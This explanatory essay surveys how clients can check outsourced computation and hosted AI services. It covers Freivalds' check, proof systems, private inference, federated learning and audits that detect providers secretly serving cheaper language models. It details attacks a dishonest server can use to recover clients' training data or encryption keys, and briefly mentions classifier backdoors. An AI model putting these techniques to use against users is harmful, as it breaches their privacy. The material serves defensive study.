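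Even a detailed specification can leave a gap. A trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not rule this out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Cryptographers can avoid listing attacks only if the specification is complete, and people can overlook things when writing a specification, just as they can when listing attacks.

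### One check for many causes

A sound check covers accidents and outside pressure as well as disgruntled employees and intruders. A matrix can come back wrong because a memory chip flipped a bit, an engineer installed the wrong version of a program, or a government ordered the provider to change certain answers. Freivalds' check catches the error with the same probability in every case. Walfish and Blumberg present this breadth as a main attraction of proof-based checking. Cloud services are large and complicated, and clients can't see inside them, but a client with a sound check needs few assumptions about what might go wrong.

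How well the common alternatives work depends more on why an answer is wrong. A client can send the same job to several machines and compare the answers, but Walfish and Blumberg note that this assumes the machines fail independently. Cloud providers often run the same hardware and software on all their machines, so one design fault could make them all return the same wrong answer. Chung and colleagues add that comparing answers does little against workers who collude.

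A client that trusts its provider, and worries only about bugs and broken chips, can sometimes use a check that takes less work. Recomputing 1,000 entries works very well when a fault spoils 1% of the matrix, but a fault that spoils a single entry will escape that check as easily as a single forgery would. A guarantee that holds against any provider covers both kinds of fault, and this breadth is perhaps the best reason for a client to want one from a provider it trusts.

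The guarantee covers the correctness of results but not secrecy, and it depends on the client's own machine being secure. An intruder there could replace the checking program or read r before the provider answers. When the check fails, the client knows the result is wrong, but it still doesn't have the correct product and can't tell whether the error came from a faulty chip or a dishonest provider.

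### Providers can study the check

Once a designer publishes a check, an attacker can spend as long as it likes looking for a way around it. Goldreich stresses that the adversary acts after the design is complete and will try attacks the designer did not foresee. He adds that systems usually break sooner or later when their designers hoped no one would try such attacks.

Chung and colleagues show that a reasonable check can quickly stop working. In their simplest scheme, the client works out the answer to a random test input in advance, then sends the provider that input and the real one in random order. If the two look alike, a provider that wants to falsify only the real answer has to guess which input is real, and the client catches it half the time. If a real input would stand out, the client disguises both with homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider compute on them while they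 are encrypted. Sending several copies of each makes a successful guess very unlikely.

Each test input works only once. A provider that later learns which inputs were tests can answer those correctly and falsify the rest, so the client needs new test inputs, and preparing each one takes as much computation as the job it is meant to check. Chung and colleagues use an idea from Gennaro and colleagues to hide the test inputs under another layer of encryption so that the client can reuse them. But the guarantee ends if the provider finds out that the client has rejected an answer, as it would if the client demanded a refund. The client must then repeat the preparation, though a further scheme in the same paper greatly reduces the computation this takes.

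Some protocols with a security proof have also failed. To avoid a long exchange of messages, designers often let the provider generate the client's random questions itself, using a technique called the Fiat-Shamir transform. The provider runs its earlier messages through a hash function, which scrambles data into a short, random-looking value, and uses the result as the next question. The standard security proof for this technique treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

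Researchers had long known that the Fiat-Shamir transform fails with any real hash function for some protocols, but those protocols had all been designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) broke a standard protocol based on the 2008 work of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum by constructing computations for which a provider can produce a convincing proof of a false result. The attack requires a specially designed computation, so it does not let a provider forge the result of an arbitrary program chosen by the client. It also does not affect the original interactive protocol, in which the client chooses its random challenges after the provider has answered.

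Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof approach is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography, and Goldreich (2006) replied that they were "utterly wrong". The 2025 attack supports a narrower complaint than theirs. The theorem behind the transform was correct, but it assumed an ideal hash function, and engineers relied on it for real ones. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such idealised models can inspire confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. A client who hears that a system is sound against every provider should still ask which assumptions the proof uses.

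This protection also helps a client less if its provider isn't trying to get around the check. A faulty chip, for example, doesn't shift its errors to the entries the client rarely recomputes. The argument from adaptation is strongest when the provider would profit from a particular false answer and deals with the client repeatedly.

### Results that feed into other results

Outsourced jobs usually consist of many steps, and an error can spread from one step to the next. Suppose the client has the provider multiply C by a third matrix, and then multiply a fourth matrix by the result. One wrong entry in C can spoil a whole row of the next product and every entry of the one after that. If the client recomputes 1,000 entries at each step, using the matrices the provider has returned, it has a 0.006% chance of catching the original error. It will find nothing wrong in the later steps, because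 the provider computed them correctly from a bad input.

If each step has a sound check, the client can add up the risks of the steps to limit the risk of a wrong final result. Suppose a job has k steps, and each check accepts a wrong result with probability at most s, whatever the provider did in the other steps. The final result can be wrong only if at least one step went wrong and passed its check, which has probability at most k × s. For 10,000 matrix products under Freivalds' check, with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and a fresh vector each time, this total is less than one in 200 trillion. A guarantee that covered only scattered errors would not provide this limit, because a provider could place a single error where it would spread furthest.

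Protocol designers rely on the same property. In the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the client needs to know how the parts of the computation connect, but working this out alone could take nearly as long as the computation itself. The client therefore asks the provider and checks the answer with a simpler version of the same protocol. The provider may lie there too, but the design allows for this because the simpler protocol is also sound against every strategy.

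Secrecy is harder to preserve when protocols run together. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true. They hoped designers could use such a proof wherever a larger protocol would otherwise need a trusted person to vouch for a claim. They had shown that this worked in particular cases, but said that even stating the general theorem would require a general framework. Researchers later found that some protocols that leak nothing when run once can leak secrets when several copies run at the same time, and Goldreich lists combining proofs among the basic problems of zero-knowledge. The argument from combination is therefore strong for correct results when each step uses fresh random choices, but secrecy needs separate analysis.

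### What the assumption does not claim

Assuming a malicious provider does not mean predicting that the provider will cheat, and the definition of soundness includes no probability that it will. Suppose a client believes that its provider will falsify one entry of a matrix with probability q. If the client uses Freivalds' check over a large field of p elements, the chance that it accepts the false matrix is at most q/p. This is negligible whether q is one in a million or one in two, so the client doesn't need to estimate q. If the client instead recomputes 1,000 entries, the chance is about 0.99994q, so its safety depends almost entirely on the provider's honesty.

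Someone can therefore believe that nearly every provider is honest and still want a guarantee against all of them. Chung and colleagues suggest that a cloud company may have a strong financial incentive to return wrong answers if those take less work to produce and clients are unlikely to notice. But they also mention clients who want to rule out accidental errors because their applications are so critical.

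Assuming a malicious provider does not imply that every client should use protection against one. Critics who call the assumption unrealistic mostly object to the resources needed to defend against unlikely attacks, and a soundness theorem does not show whether the defense is worth those resources.

If C passes the check, the client has very good reason to believe that C is the product of A and B. But the client has learned almost nothing about the provider, which may have returned the right answer only because it knew the client would check.

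## The case for assuming a provider that is curious but follows the protocol

Freivalds' check tells a client whether a matrix product is right, but the provider still sees both matrices. Clients who want to hide their data need other methods. Most researchers who develop them assume an honest-but-curious provider, which runs the agreed protocol but may study everything it sees. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems for private inference, which hides the client's inputs, the provider's weights or both while a model runs. It counted 55 systems that assume an honest-but-curious adversary, four that assume a malicious one and three whose assumption was unclear.

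### Computing on data the provider cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets the provider compute on encrypted data, and only the client holds the key to decrypt the result. Secure multi-party computation instead splits every number into shares. To split an income of 52,000 between two servers, the client picks a random number r and gives r to one server and 52,000 − r to the other, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime p. Neither share alone reveals anything about the income. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its shares of them.

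Multiplication takes more preparation. Suppose the secret numbers are x and y. The servers receive in advance shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. They then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These values look random because a and b are random. Since

xy = c + db + ea + de,

each server can now work out its own share of xy. A server that follows these steps learns nothing about x or y, as long as the two servers don't pool their shares.

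A server that departs from the protocol can learn about y. If it overstates d by δ, the formula gives xy + δ(b + e), which equals xy + δy. The answer is now off by δy, so if the client complains about a strange result, the server learns that y was not zero.

### What the milder assumption saves

Private inference is slow even when everyone follows the protocol. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on three honest-but-curious servers. Each token, a word or part of a word, took just under five minutes, so a 100-token answer would take about eight hours. In Das and colleagues' audit, the largest model that ran under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. Researchers reached that size in 2024 and have not passed it, while companies now sell access to models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. Das and colleagues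 project that a model with 70 billion weights would take minutes to hours per token.

Protection against a malicious provider requires still more time and data exchange. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rare comparison of the same task in the same software under both assumptions. The task was to check, without revealing the data, whether small changes to an image could alter how a small network classifies a handwritten digit. This took 183 seconds when the parties were assumed to be honest but curious and 586 seconds when they were assumed to be malicious. The data exchanged rose from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes.

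The researchers had also designed a protocol specifically for this task, which assumed honest-but-curious parties and took 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes. The version that protects against malicious parties, built with general-purpose software, was about 136 times slower. Most of that gap comes from the custom design, and the researchers expect a custom protocol for malicious parties to narrow it. But a client choosing today has to compare existing systems, and most research effort has gone into protocols that assume honest-but-curious parties.

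The threefold difference is only a rough guide to private inference, which is a different task. Cheng, Xia and colleagues' *Mosformer* (2025) and *SMASH* are among the systems that resist malicious parties while running large transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. But a client can't work out the overhead of malicious security by dividing one paper's running time by another's. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The other pairs differed in, or did not fully report, details such as the number of servers, the changes made to the model or the overheads counted.

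*From Models to Services* (2026) notes that every cryptographic method it covers needs the provider to run the protocol, so a client can't adopt one alone. If protecting against a malicious provider makes the service too slow or expensive to offer, the client may send its data in readable form instead. Protection against an honest-but-curious provider is a large improvement on that.

### Thieves, courts and regulated firms

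Evans and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that someone else may later obtain the provider's stored data. This reasoning applies to courts as well as thieves, since either would get only encrypted files or one set of shares. If the data is homomorphically encrypted, the provider has no key to surrender. If it is split into shares, the thief or court has to reach enough servers to reconstruct it, which is harder when unrelated companies in different countries run them.

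This protection covers what the provider has already stored, but not any later departure from the protocol. An intruder or a court order can cause such a departure even if the provider's managers would rather follow the protocol.

Regulated firms may have a different reason to accept the assumption. A hospital, for example, may trust a cloud company completely and still have no legal right to show it patient records. *EncFormer* (2026) gives clinical records, legal text and financial compliance as examples of sensitive uses. In *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi criticize the honest-but-curious assumption but accept that it may be reasonable when a firm uses encryption only to comply with regulations, or when trusted institutions cooperate on their own data.

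The assumption also fits how employees of such firms are likely to misbehave. An employee who looks through stored data may leave little trace, but one who alters the protocol has to change software that colleagues and auditors can inspect. This argument is weaker for a small provider with no auditors, or one whose managers want the data.

### Starting with the easier problem

Some researchers defend the assumption as a first step. *CryptoGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating text from encrypted prompts, calls malicious behaviour "largely orthogonal" and leaves designers to add protection against it with established techniques.

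The classic basis for this view is a general method, often called a compiler, that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987. It turns a protocol secure against honest-but-curious parties into one secure against malicious parties. Each party first commits to its input and to random numbers that the others help to choose. With every message, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the message is the one the protocol requires, given the committed values. A party that departs from the protocol cannot produce the proof, so the others stop.

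Later designs use checks with less overhead. In one common approach, the servers hold shares of every secret x and of a tag αx, where α is a secret number that no single server knows. To shift x by δ undetected, a server must also shift the tag by αδ, and it has a 1/p chance of guessing that amount. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* proposes an upgrade of this kind for its own protocol.

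The first-step argument is sound in principle, but the count of four systems in 62 suggests that few designers take the second step. Compilers also don't ensure that a party chooses a sensible input, only that it follows the protocol on the input it committed to. In machine learning, the provider's input is often the model, and a provider can do a lot of harm through its choice of weights.

### Federated learning when the server changes the model

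In federated learning, clients such as phones, or hospitals that can't share patient records, train a shared model without sending their data to the provider. The provider's server sends each client the current weights. Each client computes how its own examples would change them and returns that update. The server then averages the updates and begins another round.

The updates can contain the examples. Consider a neuron in the first layer with weights w and bias b. For an input x, it outputs w·x + b if that number is positive and zero otherwise. If L is the loss and the neuron's output is positive, then

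∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂b) x.

The client sends both derivatives, so the server can divide one by the other to get x. With a batch of examples, the update combines all the examples that activated the neuron. If only one did, the server recovers it exactly.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, first measured how much an honest-but-curious server learns this way without changing anything. With batches of 100 photographs and a layer of 1,000 neurons, the server recovered up to 21.8% of the photographs perfectly.

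The researchers then let the server choose the weights. They made a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller, so that most inputs gave a negative total and the neuron stayed silent. These "trap weights" raised the share of active neurons that responded to exactly one photograph from 4.4% to 51.4%, and the server recovered 45.7% of the photographs. With film reviews, the advantage depended on the size of the batch:

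| Reviews in a batch | Recovered by reading updates | Recovered with trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 55.2% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 25.4% | 65.4% |
| 200 | 12.8% | 25.5% |

Larger batches protect clients from both kinds of server, but *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed how to recover examples from very large ones. The attack adds a layer in which every neuron measures the same property, such as an image's brightness, but responds only above its own threshold. When the server subtracts the derivatives of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds, only the contributions of images with a brightness between those thresholds remain. If there is just one such image, the server can recover it exactly.

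With 128 thresholds, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. In another version, the server uses a single narrow band of brightness and recovers an image when it is the only one in its batch that falls within the band. Fowl and colleagues used this version to recover an exact copy of one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs. By adjusting the band, a server can capture an average of one example about every four batches, regardless of batch size.

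Boenisch and colleagues object that a layer of nearly identical neurons is easy to detect. Fowl and colleagues reply that the server can shuffle the neurons and add random ones as decoys. They also call the honest-server assumption "contrived" in this setting, because the party that wants the data also chooses the model. That criticism seems fair when a company trains a model on its customers' phones, but less so when several hospitals run the server together.

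### Why secure aggregation did not solve the problem

Secure aggregation is supposed to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The best-known versions have proofs of security against a malicious server.

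*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. The target receives the ordinary model. The other clients receive one whose neurons always output zero, so their updates are zero as well. The sum of the updates then equals the target's update, however many clients take part.

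The aggregation works correctly throughout this attack, and the proofs remain valid. The proofs guarantee that the server learns only the sum of the clients' inputs, but they don't cover how those inputs are produced. In federated learning, the server influences the inputs through the weights it sends out. A proof that one component withstands malicious behaviour therefore doesn't show that the whole system does.

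Clients could notice that their updates were entirely zero and refuse to take part. Pasquini and colleagues describe a subtler attack. It zeroes the updates to only two weights in the other clients' models, and adjusts the target's model so that those two weights change only if a particular example is in the target's batch. In tests with batches of up to 128 images, the server could detect whether the example was in the batch with about 99% accuracy.

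Pasquini and colleagues also propose a fix in which clients compute their masks from the model they received, so the masks cancel only when everyone received the same model. This adds no round of messages, but each client needs a trustworthy way to learn the others' public keys. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* likewise recommends checking that all clients have the same model.

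That check doesn't stop a server from sending everyone the same doctored model. With Fowl and colleagues' layer, the server would still recover examples, though it would not know whose they were unless the examples themselves revealed it. Clients can add random noise to their updates, but this makes the model less accurate, and Fowl and colleagues could still make out private images at a noise level of 0.01. Many deployed systems have the server add the noise instead, but a malicious server can leave it out.

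### What a client's reaction reveals about its key

The secrecy of homomorphic encryption can also fail if the provider returns a malformed result and then watches what the client does, even though the provider handles only encrypted data and updates.

A simplified scheme shows how. Let the secret key be a list of bits, s₁ to sₙ, and let an encrypted number consist of the values c₀ to cₙ. To decrypt it, the client computes

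c₀ + c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ

and rounds away a small amount of random noise that the encryption added. Suppose the provider adds a large number k to c₁ before returning a result. If s₁ is 0, nothing changes. If s₁ is 1, the decrypted answer shifts by k and probably looks like nonsense. A client that asks the provider to run the job again reveals that s₁ is 1, and one that carries on as usual suggests that it is 0. The provider can repeat this for every bit, and then decrypt everything the client ever sent under that key.

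Real schemes are more complicated, but Viand and colleagues report that practical key-recovery attacks exist for all the major ones. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) observes that data stay private if a malicious party refuses to send a message and the computation stops. But a provider that keeps answering can do more damage.

Requiring the provider to prove that it performed the agreed computation would catch the change to c₁, but Viand and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the provider contributes secret weights of its own. Suppose the agreed computation is x·w₁ + w₂, where x is the client's encrypted input and the provider chooses w₁ and w₂. The provider can set w₁ to zero and w₂ to anything it likes, and still truthfully prove that it did the calculation. It can also choose weights so large that the noise in the result makes decryption fail. The proof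 therefore also has to show that the weights lie in a permitted range.

Viand and colleagues built such proofs and timed them on a rented machine with 16 virtual processors. One encrypted multiplication and addition took 0.011 seconds without a proof. Proving it took 305 and 473 seconds with the two faster proof systems, though the client could check either proof in under 0.2 seconds. Running the computation in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner, took 1.1 seconds but required trusting the hardware's maker. The researchers considered the overhead of proofs acceptable for valuable applications that can wait for an answer.

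Even a client that cares only about secrecy, and would accept an occasional wrong answer, has to worry about a provider that returns wrong answers on purpose.

### When the milder assumption is reasonable

The assumption is easiest to defend when the client trusts the people who run the service but not everyone who might later see their records. One example is a hospital that encrypts its files to meet a legal requirement and uses a cloud company with independent auditors. If the protection relies on splitting data into shares held by different servers, those servers should also have different owners with little reason to cooperate.

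The client should give the provider as little feedback as possible. It could send one encrypted batch, decide beforehand how many times to run the job, and use a new key for the next batch. A new key alone would not be enough, because a provider could make the answer fail only if a patient had a certain illness, and a complaint would then reveal the diagnosis even if the key stayed secret. Services that answer customers' questions all day can hardly avoid giving such feedback, so assuming that the provider follows the protocol is riskier for them.

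In federated learning, how well clients can protect themselves depends on who controls the model. Hospitals that designed it together can inspect its layers, compare the copies they receive and add their own noise. Phone owners usually run whatever the provider's app downloads. A provider that also writes the app could make it send the data directly, so clients would be relying on the provider's honesty whatever protocol it claimed to use.

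## The case for treating the provider as a business that cheats when it pays

A provider with contracts to renew and a reputation to protect may behave well because cheating would lose it money, even if the client cannot rely on its honesty. Researchers who take this view assume that the provider will cheat whenever it profits from doing so, and look for arrangements that remove the profit. Occasional audits, with a penalty for cheating, can then replace a proof of every result.

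*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a provider selling access to a language model can profit by cheating. It can secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or pad its answers with meaningless tokens to raise the bill.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a provider gains g by cheating and the client catches it with probability p. Let F be everything the provider loses if caught, including refunds, fines and future business. Cheating loses money on average when

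p × F > g.

If a provider answers a million requests a month for one client, and a cheaper model would save it one cent per request, diverting 5% of the requests to that model saves $500 a month. Suppose the client audits 60 answers chosen at random, using a test that detects one in ten of the cheaper model's answers. Each audited answer then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the provider, and the audit catches it with probability 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. Cheating pays only if being caught would cost the provider less than about $1,900. If the test detected all of the cheaper model's answers, the probability would rise to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the break-even penalty would fall to about $525.

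A client with the weaker test can compensate by repeating the audit every month. Twelve monthly audits of 60 answers would catch the same provider with probability 97%. A provider that diverts more requests is more likely to be caught. Diverting all of them saves $10,000 a month, but a single audit with the weaker test catches the provider 99.8% of the time.

These figures are correct only if the test never flags an honest answer. If it flags one honest answer in 100, an audit of 60 answers will raise at least one false alarm against an honest provider 45% of the time. In practice, an auditor therefore has to tolerate a few flagged answers, and so needs more queries to catch a cheat.

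The penalty for cheating may also be smaller than the client hopes. Operators without a transparent identity ran most of the shadow APIs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified, and such operators could abandon a discredited name and start again under a new one.

The calculation gives a very different result for a backdoor. Suppose Snoogle's loan classifier misbehaves on one application in a billion, and Snoogle uses this once to help an accomplice obtain $5 million that nobody will repay. A random audit of 60 applications has about six chances in 100 million of including a trigger, so the penalty would have to exceed $83 trillion to deter Snoogle. An informant or an investigation into the unpaid loan might raise the chance of detection to one in a thousand, but the penalty would still have to exceed $5 billion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so no realistic fine would be large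 enough. Deterrence works best against cheating that brings in a little money many times, because each repetition gives the client another chance to notice.

### Turning detection into a penalty

In security against covert adversaries, the deterrence factor ε corresponds to p. With n scrambled copies of the computation, Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol gives ε = 1 − 1/n, so even 100 copies leave a cheat a 1% chance of escaping. No practical number of copies would come close to Freivalds' check, which accepts a wrong matrix less than once in two billion billion attempts. But two copies are enough to deter a provider that would gain $500 by cheating, if being caught costs it more than $1,000. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* describes protocols of this kind as significantly more efficient than those that withstand malicious parties.

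The protocol doesn't set F, which depends on what the client can do after catching the provider cheating. In the basic version, the client knows that the provider cheated but can't prove it to anyone else, so the provider could deny it and keep its other customers. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls this lack of proof a drawback that rules out many practical uses.

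In the protocol from *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012), a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about that party's input, and nobody can forge one to frame an honest party. Asharov and Orlandi believe cheats would fear public humiliation or legal action so much more than private detection that even a small probability of detection, ε, would deter them. They did not measure this effect, which depends on customers or courts acting on the certificate.

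### Payments that reward the right answer

Azar and Micali's rational proofs build the incentive into the price. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of a million old applications meets some complicated rule. Snoogle reports a share y. The bank picks one application at random, checks it, and sets b to 1 if it meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't. It then pays Snoogle a maximum fee multiplied by

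1 − (b − y)².

If the true share is q and Snoogle reports y, Snoogle expects to receive a fraction 1 − q(1 − q) − (y − q)² of the maximum fee. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when y = q. Snoogle therefore earns the most on average by reporting the true share, even though the bank has checked only one application in a million. Azar and Micali used this formula, the Brier score, which was designed for grading weather forecasts.

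Under the bank's formula, a slightly wrong answer earns almost as much as the right one. If the true share is 30% and Snoogle reports 31%, it loses one ten-thousandth of the maximum fee, which is $1 if that fee is $10,000. Snoogle would therefore do better to examine a few thousand applications and estimate the rest. To make the full computation worthwhile, the bank would have to raise the fee until the extra money Snoogle earned for the last small improvement in accuracy covered the cost of the extra work. Even then, a third party could offer Snoogle more for a false answer than Snoogle would lose under the formula.

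### Two providers and a referee

A client can also check providers against each other. Sending the same job to several and taking a majority vote works only if most of them are honest. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed in 2011, one honest provider is enough. If two providers start from the same data and return different results, their computations must have diverged at some first step. A referee who finds that step can redo it and see who was wrong. The referee needs so little computing power that the client can be the referee.

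*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning. In a training run of 8,000 steps, for example, each provider saves the state of the model at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends the referee a hash of each one, a short value that commits the provider to that state. If the final results differ, the referee compares the hashes to find the first interval of 400 steps in which they diverge. Both providers rerun that interval with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20 to find the single disputed step. The reruns add about 5% to the original work.

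One training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute. The providers therefore also send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in the step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. If the providers used different inputs, the referee uses the earlier hashes to identify which of them departed from the agreed data. If they used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recomputes that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

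The method requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary hardware does not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the additions. On one high-end processor, it made a language model with a billion weights 58% slower to run and 67% slower to train. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. They put the total computation, including the second provider's work, at less than ten times the original, whereas cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times the original.

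The software worked only at one numerical precision and on one processor at a time, while companies train large models on thousands. The guarantee also fails if every provider cheats in the same way, because the referee steps in only when results differ. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent from the same data centre. A client could reduce the temptation to cheat by collecting both commitments before either provider sees the other's, which would stop a lazy provider from copying. The client would still have to pay two companies for every job it sends to both.

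Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use refereed delegation, though for ordinary programs rather than machine learning. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) take these uses as evidence that the method can work when both parties are strategic and have opposing interests, even if neither is honest by nature.

Canetti and colleagues study how a client can find out which of two finished models is better, which can't be determined from a correct training record. In a simple version, the client sends a random sample of inputs to two competing providers, who report both models' predictions and the right answer for each input. If the providers disagree about any value, the client checks one such value itself and after that believes the provider that reported it correctly. The client might therefore need only one expensive laboratory experiment to compare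 two models that predict how proteins interact. A more precise version can tell apart models whose error rates are both tiny, but Canetti and colleagues show that it generally requires an impractical amount of computation from the providers.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Most clients of hosted language models have one provider and see only text, so they have to infer from the answers whether the provider is serving the advertised model. The usual approach is to compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

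Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods of detecting model substitution against providers that try to hide it. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised copy, which stores its weights less precisely to save money, were right only about half the time. Statistical tests on the answers' text needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Some services also report the probability the model gave each token, which should allow a more precise comparison, but these probabilities vary between machines even when the provider is honest. A later version of the paper's abstract calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware instead.

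Researchers have since developed better tests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one in which the client sends ordinary-looking prompts, so the provider can't easily recognise an audit. For each prompt, the client generates many answers with its own copy of the model, scores them, and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the provider is honest, every rank is equally likely.

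Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used much shorter answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, one model answered 42 every time, while another favoured 47 and a third 53. Bruckner put ten questions of this kind to 165 models in four languages and treated each model's pattern of answers as its fingerprint. A client can check a provider by comparing the fingerprint of the provider's model with that of a trusted copy, and rejects the provider if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

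With all 40 combinations of question and language, at about 15 answers each, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning its threshold can be set so that it wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest providers and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the rate was 10.6%. Such an audit costs a few cents at most.

An error rate of 10.6% limits how harshly a client can punish a provider that fails the test. Suppose five providers in a hundred replace the advertised model completely. The test would catch four or five of them and also flag about ten honest ones. Repeating the test might not clear those ten, because honest companies run the same model with different software and settings, which can shift its answers in every test. The fingerprint is also of little use for detecting partial substitution. If a provider diverts 5% of requests, on average fewer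 than one in each set of 15 answers will come from the cheaper model.

### Catching a provider that substitutes only some answers

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. The client needs its own copy of the advertised model, so the test works only for models with public weights. For each token in an answer, the client calculates how surprising the token is to that model, which is the negative logarithm s of the probability the model gives it. The client then subtracts the average surprise H that the model would expect at that point. If σ² is the variance of the surprise, the whole answer gets the score

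z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².

Answers from the advertised model should score close to zero, and few should score above 3. But an honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, which shifts all its scores. The client finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A cheaper model tends to produce a few answers that look odd at any temperature.

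The researchers set the limit on odd answers by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and taking the most tolerant threshold. In one set of tests, the audit raised an alarm if more than five answers in 200 scored above 3. Across 26 endpoints (access points to hosted models) that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, and for most it was below 1%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

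The researchers then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. The table shows the chance of detecting the cheating with 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and answers were limited to 400 tokens.

| Model that replaced it | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
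| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The test almost always missed Qwen3.6-27B when the answers came from its developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. It is the previous release of the advertised model and has the same number of weights, so a provider would probably save little by running it instead. The test was much better at detecting models that are cheaper to run, such as Qwen3.8-Flash. This favours the economic view, since an audit doesn't have to catch substitutions that earn the provider nothing.

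Detection was harder with short answers. The chance of catching the outside provider's Qwen3.6-27B at 10% substitution fell from 69% to 33%, though using 400 requests raised it to 62%. When Mei and colleagues set two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer tests.

An alarm also doesn't show that a provider meant to deceive anyone. One endpoint openly added its own instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A client would need to rule out such explanations before demanding a penalty. Estimating the share of requests the provider diverted would help settle the size of a refund. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a test for resellers that is meant to estimate this share as well as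 detect complete substitution.

### Audits that need the provider's help

One earlier scheme lets a client who has received an answer ask for a summary of the model's internal activity, as evidence that the advertised model produced it. But a dishonest provider can answer with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when a client asks for the evidence.

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, has the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity before it knows which parts the client will check. With each answer, the provider sends a hash that fixes this record, which covers every token and is produced by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many separate features. The client then picks tokens at random, and the provider has to reveal the record for those tokens. The client checks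 that the revealed parts match the hash and compares the features with reference values for the advertised model.

The check rejected all 17 dishonest set-ups that Liu tried, including cheaper models trained to resemble the advertised one. All 17 evaded a version of the earlier scheme. Keeping the record added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one at a time. The advertised models had only 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Liu set the rejection threshold for the smallest model from just 112 honest runs, and calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6%.

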